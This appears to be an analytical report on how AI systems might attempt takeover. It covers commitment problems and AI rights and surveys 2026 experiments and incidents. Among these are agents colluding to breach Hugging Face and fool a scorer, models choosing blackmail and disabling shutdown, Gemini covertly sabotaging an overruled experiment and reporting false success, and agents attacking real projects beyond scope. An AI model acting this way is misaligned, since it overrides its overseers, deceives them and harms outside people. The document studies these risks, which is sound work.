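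Now suppose that a year from now the AI would win with a probability of 0.9. It could then expect to get 80% by fighting and would not accept less, so humans would keep at most 20%. The AI can promise today that humans will keep 75%, and it may benefit from making that promise, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Humans can expect more from fighting now than from waiting, so they attack, even though both sides would have preferred the agreement.

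A slower shift is less dangerous. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 0.2 to 0.3, humans could still keep up to 80% next year, more than they can expect from fighting now. If we ignore what the AI could give humans during the year itself, a deal in this example becomes impossible only when the AI's chance rises by more than 0.2, which is again the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

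A close race between AI developers keeps any one AI from getting far ahead of the others, but all of them together could still gain rapidly on humans, which is the shift that matters here.

In this example humans strike first because they are losing power. An AI has the same reason to strike when it expects its developer to replace or retrain it. The developer might offer to keep it running, but the AI could not enforce the offer, and after retraining it might no longer want to enforce it. The square-root AI in the worked example is in this position when it expects to be replaced.

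Bargaining can cause trouble when the thing at stake is itself a source of power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938, where a concession to Germany also made Germany stronger in later disputes. Computing power is similar, because if people gave an AI chips as part of a deal, it would be in a better position to demand more the next time.

Sometimes two sides distrust each other so much that neither seriously tries to bargain. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than bargaining*, gives the example of the Allies, who demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they did not believe a deal with Hitler would be enforceable. But he notes that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if the two sides can't make binding promises. Commitment problems therefore make war more likely but not inevitable. However, a conflict between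 humans and AI might be over too soon for the two sides to learn to trust each other.

### Giving AIs something to lose

If the trouble is that humans and AIs can't make binding promises, the law might help. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma under present law. In such a situation, each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. These numbers, chosen for illustration, have that structure:

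| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 3, AI 3 | Humans 0, AI 4 |
| Humans attack | Humans 4, AI 0 | Humans 1, AI 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI does attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had attacked.

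Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both. *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights*, a summary of their argument on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that trades a cure for cancer for computing power to use for its own goals.

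Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. With the numbers in the table, a side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 1 more in that round than it would by staying peaceful. If the partner never trusts it again, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so attacking is a mistake for a side that cares enough about those rounds.

This reasoning fails if one attack can permanently defeat every rival. An AI that took over the world would not have to worry about losing its partners' trust, and if victory brought it a payoff of 4 in every round from then on, attacking would be the better choice. According to the forum summary, the gains from long-term trade would be astronomically higher than the payoff from a single destructive conflict. That is plausible while an AI depends on people for chips, electricity and maintenance, but less so once it could supply these itself, because a conqueror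 would also keep the world's future growth.

AI rights would therefore do the most good before any AI was close to winning. They would raise the value of the peaceful option. If the square-root AI's lawful share rose from 1% to 10%, it would need a 32% chance of success, rather than 10%, before it attempted takeover. But this works only if the AI expects to keep its share, so a developer that could still replace or retrain the AI at will would undo much of the benefit. Property would also help the AI prepare an attack, since it could buy chips, build robots and hire people.

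Someone also has to enforce these rights. If one AI became stronger than every court and army, no one could force it to keep its contracts. If there were several strong AIs, the others could still enforce the law against one that broke it. Rivals thus make takeover less attractive by lowering its chance of success and making peaceful deals more reliable, at least if they don't collude against humans.

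### When the second alternative holds

An AI with strong rivals would have good reason to attempt takeover if all of these statements were true:

1. It can carry out long plans, and it cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful.
2. It expects little from peace, because its lawful share would be small, its developer would soon replace it, or nobody could hold humans to their promises.
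3. Its chance of success is high enough to make the gamble better than peace, after allowing for the damage of a war, its inhibitions and the cost of failure.
4. It does not expect a better chance later.

These conditions could well hold for some AIs, since none of them requires an AI to be ahead of everyone else. An AI might also attempt takeover because it overestimates its chances. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that an AI judges its chances fairly well, but if thousands of AIs made slightly different estimates, the most overconfident would be most likely to act.

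The AIs with the strongest reasons to attempt takeover would often be among the least likely to succeed. An AI that is falling behind, or that expects to be replaced next month, may try even with a 1% chance of success. One that is gaining strength can wait, and if others know how strong it is, it can bargain for better terms.

Many weak attempts could add up to a serious risk. If a hundred AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But people would probably improve their defences after each failure. If each failed attempt made the next one 10% less likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would stay below 10%, however many attempts followed.

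## Whether many AIs would act as one

Other AIs make takeover less attractive to an AI only if they would oppose the attempt. If they joined forces with it instead, competition among AIs would no longer protect humans, even though no single system had captured nearly all power. Such a coalition would not fit neatly into either of Matthew Barnett's alternatives.

### Four kinds of coalition

The tightest coalition would consist of copies of one model that all want the same outcome. If a thousand copies want as many paperclips as possible and don't care which of them makes the paperclips, they have nothing to bargain about. They might still misunderstand one another or do the same work twice, but none would gain by betraying the rest. They would be close to a single agent, and Bostrom's "singleton" can have many parts.

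Copies of an AI may instead each favour themselves. Philosophers call a preference indexical if what it refers to depends on who has it, as with "I want to keep running". Two copies with identical weights could both have this preference and compete for the last free machine. Such copies would cooperate only when each expected to benefit.

Models from different developers could share an interest in opposing humans even if their goals differed. One might have the goal of proving theorems and another of making money, but both would be less likely to succeed if people shut them down or retrained them. If they formed an alliance, it might end once humans were no longer a threat, and each model would have to plan for that from the start.

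Finally, rival AIs with opposed goals might strike a bargain. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the race between the United States and China continues, and each country's leading AI is misaligned. The governments rely on these AIs to negotiate a treaty to end the arms race. The AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which the governments expect to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 instead serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and it eventually wipes out humanity.

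The two AIs in the scenario avoid the commitment problem by handing power to a new system that they built together, so neither has to trust the other to keep a promise. Each would have to check that the new system had the agreed goals, which nobody can do reliably with today's models. Both AIs would also have to be misaligned at the same time, and each would have to expect at least as much from the deal as from warning its own government. The scenario illustrates how a bargain might work, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

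### How alike AI systems would be

Arguments that many AIs would act as one often start from their similarity. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that advanced AIs will probably be similarly well aligned. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so a developer will run many copies of one model rather than train a new one for each job. Specialised versions usually start from the same model, and competitors tend to copy what has already worked. If the first very advanced AI is misaligned, most of the others probably will be too, even if progress is gradual.

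Matthew Barnett expects more variety among AIs. He argues that several projects will train their own models, and that further training for particular uses will create differences even among AIs that started from the same model. He also sees no strong reason for copies of an AI to unite automatically, because each copy may want things for itself in particular.

Hubinger's argument is a fairly strong warning that alignment could fail in many systems at once. It is a weaker argument that those systems would act as one, because AIs can be misaligned in the same way and still compete. For example, if every AI learned to care only about its own reward, they would have a good reason to fight over whatever supplied the reward.

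Similar AIs could still be poor checks on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A monitor might therefore overlook the same things as an AI it was checking from another company, even if the two weren't colluding.

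### Coordination and its costs

AIs have some clear advantages over people when working together. They can exchange long messages almost instantly and pass on a complete record of what they have done. Future systems might share their internal states directly, which could convey much more than words. An organisation made up of AIs with the same goal would have no staff who put their own careers first.

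AIs might also be able to make commitments that others could verify. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) examines programs that play the game once and can read each other's code. One of these programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program will cooperate. Each copy's choice depends on the other's, but a theorem of mathematical logic guarantees that both can find the proof. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because no valid proof could show that the defector will cooperate.

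Current AI systems can't verify how a partner will behave by inspecting its weights. These are billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them what a model will do in a complicated situation. An AI would also need to confirm that its partner was running the weights it had inspected.

Matthew Barnett thinks arguments from decision theory misunderstand why coordination is hard. Even agents that want to cooperate have to share information, time their actions and avoid wasting effort, and these problems tend to grow with the size of the group. He expects AIs to get better at this gradually, so people would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before AIs coordinated perfectly. He thinks humans will probably hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating, and that flawless coordination is a problem for later generations. His argument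 depends on people noticing the change and being willing to act on it.

AIs would also need a reason to exclude humans. Suppose humans own 40% of the world's resources and ten AIs own 6% each. If the AIs took everything and divided it equally, each would have 10%, a gain of two thirds. If humans owned only 1%, each AI would go from 9.9% to 10%, a gain of about 1%. The AIs therefore have the most to gain from excluding humans while humans still own a lot, which is also when humans are best able to fight back.

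A conspiracy also has to stay secret. If each of a hundred AIs had an independent 1% chance of warning people, there would be only a 37% chance that none of them did. But copies of one model may not decide independently, so a hundred copies could be much more likely to keep the secret than a hundred unrelated AIs. Matthew Barnett suggests that people could weaken any grievance AIs share by giving them legal rights, which would also make informing on a conspiracy more attractive.

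### The case for competition

People who expect AIs to remain rivals can point to how power is distributed today. Matthew Barnett notes that wealth, national power and company revenue are very unequal, but a single person, country or company rarely has more than 80% of the total. This is a reasonable starting point if AIs behave like separate people or companies. We can't tell from it whether they will, and a large group of copies of one AI might be more like one company than like thousands.

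Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that lasting competition between AIs is a real possibility and would be better for humans than rule by one AI. A breakthrough takes time to turn into power, and rivals only have to find a way to resist, which is usually quicker than finding a way to dominate. Wu thinks humans would be more likely to survive if they were ruled by several AIs than by one, even if the AIs cared nothing for people. One AI might stop another from exterminating humanity if it thought the other would gain more from doing so than it would itself.

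Rival AIs might also be more inclined to unite against the strongest AI than against humans, just as states have often united against a neighbour that was becoming too powerful. Humans could then be useful allies, but only while they had something to contribute. Even while defending themselves against the leader, the rival AIs could agree among themselves to take what humans owned. Wu's definition of competition also assumes that the AIs have different goals and that none can control the others, so it leaves out the coalitions that would be most dangerous.

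### Experiments on collusion

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing companies in a simulated market. Each copy had instructions to maximise its own company's long-run profit. The copies could see past prices but could not message one another. They still kept prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Copies with opposed interests can therefore cooperate without an explicit agreement, at least in a simple game played many times.

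*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies on tasks that would lead to another model being shut down. Nobody told the models to protect it, but some made deliberate errors or disabled the shutdown mechanism. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism nearly every time if the other model had been cooperative in the past, and much less often if it had not. The situations were invented, and a model may have been playing the part the story seemed to call for. Protecting one model in a test is also very different from planning to disempower humans.

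### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation among AIs happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

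OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way, so many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used this service to leave a message asking for ideas.

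Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks and could have passed the test by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI would use an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it.

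One agent with a large computing budget became a leading organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents divided up projects, set up personal mailboxes and let others veto risky steps. This did not always work, as agents ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto its plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Matthew Barnett has coordination problems like these in mind. They arose even though nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, but they did not prevent a large attack.

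On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. About 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's data and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

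OpenAI's agents had been using similar message boards since May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found agents using one and decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were. This gives reason to doubt Matthew Barnett's expectation that people would notice growing coordination and pull back in time.

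The cooperation also outlasted many of the agents involved. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents passed their efforts on to two later generations, which worked undetected for weeks. The outside investigators could say little about this because OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

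### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers or strengthening the group. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

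AI agents can evidently form a coalition against the people in charge without any shared hostility towards them. The agents in this case were trying to pass a test, and the investigators do not describe any plan to disempower humans. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving people. Many knew they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

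Each agent had its own task to pass, so in that respect the agents resembled copies that favour themselves. Yet they shared discoveries freely, and the investigators noticed none trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gain information for the others. Cotra calls this peer altruism in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

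The agents' sacrifices may have been smaller than they appear. Many volunteers had little computing time left or believed they had already ruined their own chances by seeing the correct answer. Other agents sometimes pressured them heavily. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment called off its own attempt because it risked failing its task. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had sometimes collaborated with other agents in training, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions.

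Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She finds it plausible that they could later recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found it useful to communicate and hide what they were doing. If so, the coalition might have broken up once its members passed the test. Cotra's path to takeover requires agents with longer-lasting goals, and the incident is much better evidence that agents can organise than that they have such goals.

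### The agents that held back

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, so at most about 50 did not. About 500 of the board's 1,200 users never took part, but many of them were inactive at the time and had no chance to refuse.

Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay away. Another kept using stolen access but avoided anything that might delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request data, another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. Copies of a model can therefore reach different decisions, and an objection from one can restrain another.

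But no agent warned a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so was about six in a million. So either each agent's chance of speaking up was much lower than 1%, or their decisions were closely linked. Agents that decline to join but tell no one do little to protect humans. If the agents had had a simple way to contact a person, at least a few might have reported what was happening.

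### Whether rival models would have joined

About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal OpenAI research model, and the others ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using an earlier message board, so the model may have learned to look for messages from other agents. Wijk and colleagues suggest that having the same or similar models and tasks also helped the agents understand messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own.

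A model from another company would not have had this shared history. If its job had been to defend Hugging Face, it would have had a reason to oppose the attack. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence about copies of one model than about a coalition of rivals like the one in *AI 2027*. Sol's involvement is a small sign that cooperation can spread from one model to another, but both models came from the same developer and were taking the same test. Other companies' agents have also improvised message boards in separate incidents, but that doesn't show they would cooperate with a competitor's agents. A direct test would give models from different developers a shared message board, conflicting tasks and an easy way to alert people.

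The investigation itself relied on an AI to judge other AIs, because the records were far too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues used copies of Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, a copy did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. A second copy then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The investigators found no specific sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Bad judgement would explain its mistakes just as well as a wish to protect other agents would. A model from another developer would have been a more independent reviewer, although it might have missed some of the same things.

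## What AI systems have done in experiments and incidents

An AI that tried to take over despite strong rivals would have to act knowing that others might detect it and fight back. No AI is known to have tried this, but researchers can study what AI systems do when they could gain something smaller by breaking the rules and might be caught. They have put models in staged dilemmas, set them against one another in war games and measured how much risk they accept. In 2026, AI agents also broke rules on the real internet.

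### Models that face replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment, from June 2025, a model handled email at a fictional company. It learned from the messages that someone planned to replace it and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers left the model no real options except to accept its replacement or try blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which an executive was stuck in a room running out of oxygen and models often left him to die. Anthropic called this scenario highly improbable.

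*From 8B to Frontier*, an independent study from May 2026, repeated the experiment on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs for each version. It also tested some models on a version about leaking secrets and the one about the trapped executive. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model took the harmful action without any special instructions.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking secrets | Letting the executive die |
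|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The study also varied what the models were told about supervision. GPT-4.1 chose blackmail in 71% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and in about 95% when told that no human would see them. DeepSeek V3.2's rate hardly changed, at 94% and 98% respectively. The prospect of detection therefore had at most a slight deterrent effect, and GPT-4.1's lower rate may not reflect deterrence at all, since mentioning a compliance team also hints at how to behave. A plain instruction not to endanger people reduced GPT-4.1's rate to 9%.

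The low rates of the newest Claude and GPT models are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the blackmail story as a test in all 100 runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. But Anthropic withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 from the system card it published with the model, because the model so often noticed that it was in a test. Anthropic wrote there that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

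The high rates are also open to doubt. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the older Claude models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. The models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The Next Web (2026) objects that blackmail harms the victim just as much if the AI is only playing a part. That is true of blackmail, which takes one email, but a takeover against strong rivals would take much longer, and a model would have to keep playing its part while the situation grew less and less like the story.

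Kutasov and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour away. Training on about 10,000 examples of models resisting similar temptations lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that included good ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. So did a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own moral dilemmas, and the model trained on them also behaved better in other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitations of the test, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, and an opportunity to take over would be very unfamiliar.

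*Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises a Palisade Research experiment that tested how 13 models responded to shutdown in more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The highest rate was 97%, in trials that explicitly instructed the model not to interfere. Finishing the task may have been the models' only aim. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a simpler choice between continuing and stopping, and cautions that a preference for continuing doesn't demonstrate a wish to survive.

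*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish self-preservation bias from reasonable doubts about a replacement. A model decides twice whether a company should replace its AI with one that scores better, first as the AI in use and then as the proposed replacement. The facts are the same both times, so a model that objects to the cost of switching only when it would be replaced is favouring itself.

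### Covert resistance

In the blackmail test, the person the model threatened knew about the threat at once. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that would act in secret. In one scenario, a model worked as a research assistant at an AI company. It had objected on ethical grounds to the team's plan to remove another model's internal representations of introspection, but the project leader had overruled it.

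Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that the team would notice if it openly cancelled the experiment, and would probably restart it. It instead changed the experiment so that nothing would be removed, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gillen and Barnett expect a misaligned AI to behave like this when it isn't strong enough to win an open conflict, although Gemini was trying to protect another model rather than gain power.

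Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 11 of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and the other ten models never did in 200. Many of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. The comparison between models may be unfair, because Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produced bad behaviour partly by trying out versions on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini raised the possibility that it was in a test. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show that suspicion caused the sabotage.

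Another experiment tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what will happen after its task ends. Developers use models to label other models' work, and the labels can affect how they train later models. Lynch and colleagues gave such judges records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, compared with 17% when told that the opposite label would be penalised. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%.

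Some Claude models therefore act on what might happen to later models, at least when all they have to do is give a false label. In the earlier worked example, replacement could give the AI a reason to fight only if it had a concern of this kind. The records involved causes that Claude models tend to defend, which may be why the four other companies' models in the comparison gave wrong labels at most 14% of the time. Most of the Claude judges' errors also disappeared when they could decline to give a label. Their error rates then ranged from 4% to 27%, so some judges still gave false labels when they could have declined.

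### Simulated crises

War games come closer to a contest between strong rivals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of hostile nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

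In simulated war games, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation replaced its action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

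GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a time limit. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 stands for all-out nuclear war, its typical peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. This fits the reasoning about an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, because a player that will lose by waiting has more reason to gamble. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

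The opponents had plenty of warning. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of threatening and then holding back might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. A long record of restraint can make rivals less ready for an attack, and they can deter one only if they are ready for it.

Payne's models were playing national leaders, and every game had a winner, so a player that conceded had little to gain. The games therefore don't establish that AIs prefer war to compromise. In an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Payne describes, OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that hostile opponents exploited them. Gemini was ruthless in both the tournament and the war games. Models from the same developer can evidently look peaceful in one game and warlike in another, so it is risky to infer from either how an AI would act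 on goals of its own.

### Attitudes to risk

In theory, researchers could predict an AI's choice from how it values large gains, which they can estimate by offering it gambles. Suppose a model values $25 for certain the same as a 50% chance of $100. That fits an AI that values money at its square root, because √25 is half of √100. An AI that valued money linearly would value the gamble the same as $50 for certain.

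*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how dangerous a model rates a situation from what it then chooses to do. The study uses both to calculate how strongly the model responds to danger and whether it leans towards caution or boldness. The distinction is useful because an AI might risk a takeover attempt either because it is bold or because it overestimates its chances, and better information would help only if it overestimates them. As the title suggests, not every model has a consistent risk attitude.

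Even a consistent attitude to small risks is weak evidence of an AI's attitude to large ones. Suppose two AIs each own 10,000 units of resources, and one values them linearly while the other values them at their square root. Both would accept an even chance of winning 11 units or losing 10, so a researcher who saw only small bets like this could not tell them apart. If they were offered an even chance of ending up with 21,000 units or nothing, the linear AI would accept, because the bet is worth 10,500 to it and its current resources are worth 10,000. The other AI would refuse, because the bet is worth only about 72 to it (half of √21,000) and its current resources are worth 100.

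### Agents that left their tests

Incidents avoid some of the problems of staged experiments because the targets are real. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in ten of those runs that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

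In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

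AISI had made such behaviour easier by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look impossible, although agents overstepped in others where it was solvable. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but according to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as off limits.

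The agents were trying to solve the exercise. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. No agent attacked AISI's own systems or tried to break out of its contained environment, which an agent seeking lasting freedom might have done. AISI couldn't determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

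Two months later, AISI published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a fully simulated internet, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI stated the limits more clearly in the instructions.

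Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. An agent that asks for permission is at least responding to the possibility that someone may object. AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

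OpenAI's system card for Astra is more favourable, describing the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra had 34 serious violations in 54,218 tasks and Sol had 73. Both findings could be correct, since a model may be more obedient in everyday work and still go further when a hard hacking task leaves it few options. Even at Astra's rate of about one in 1,600 tasks, a million tasks would produce more than 600 serious violations.

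### Breaches of real organisations

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its hacking evaluations. According to Help Net Security, an outside company's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files.

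Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that tried to coerce someone outside any test. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. As in the 2025 blackmail scenario, the agent put pressure on a person who was blocking it, but it had much less at stake and acted in public, where the volunteer could respond.

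### What small violations suggest about large ones

In the incidents where the agents' goal is known, they broke rules to complete tasks that people had given them. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test does not need to control the world, so these incidents are weak evidence that an AI would seek such control.

Incidents in which an agent attacks a real organisation to pass a test may be stronger evidence about risk, because the agent accepts a chance of detection for a very small gain. Suppose it believes that it has a 30% chance of success and that people will otherwise catch it. If it weighs the odds at all, it must think getting caught is less than about 43% as bad as passing the test is good (0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43). If it valued control of the world a thousand times as much as passing the test, and thought getting caught would be no worse, it might attempt a takeover with a chance of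 success well below 1%.

That calculation assumes that the agent knew the odds and saw itself as breaking a rule. AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models called their conduct wrong in fewer than half of cases and often described it as permitted. An agent that thinks it is allowed to do something isn't weighing the risk of getting caught. It might behave quite differently in a takeover attempt, because no instructions could seem to permit one.

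These agents may also have had very little to lose by getting caught, because a test run ends soon whatever happens. An AI that expected to keep running and to earn a growing share of resources would have more to lose. The agents' behaviour is a better guide to what an AI might do if it expected its developer to replace it next month, because it would be in a similar position.

An agent that pays little attention to detection is easier to stop. The Mythos 5 agent's internet traffic set off the alarm that ended AISI's exercise, and the agent had not persuaded any volunteers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage happened only in a simulation, but it is more worrying in this respect because Gemini considered how people would respond to open resistance and chose a method they were less likely to notice.
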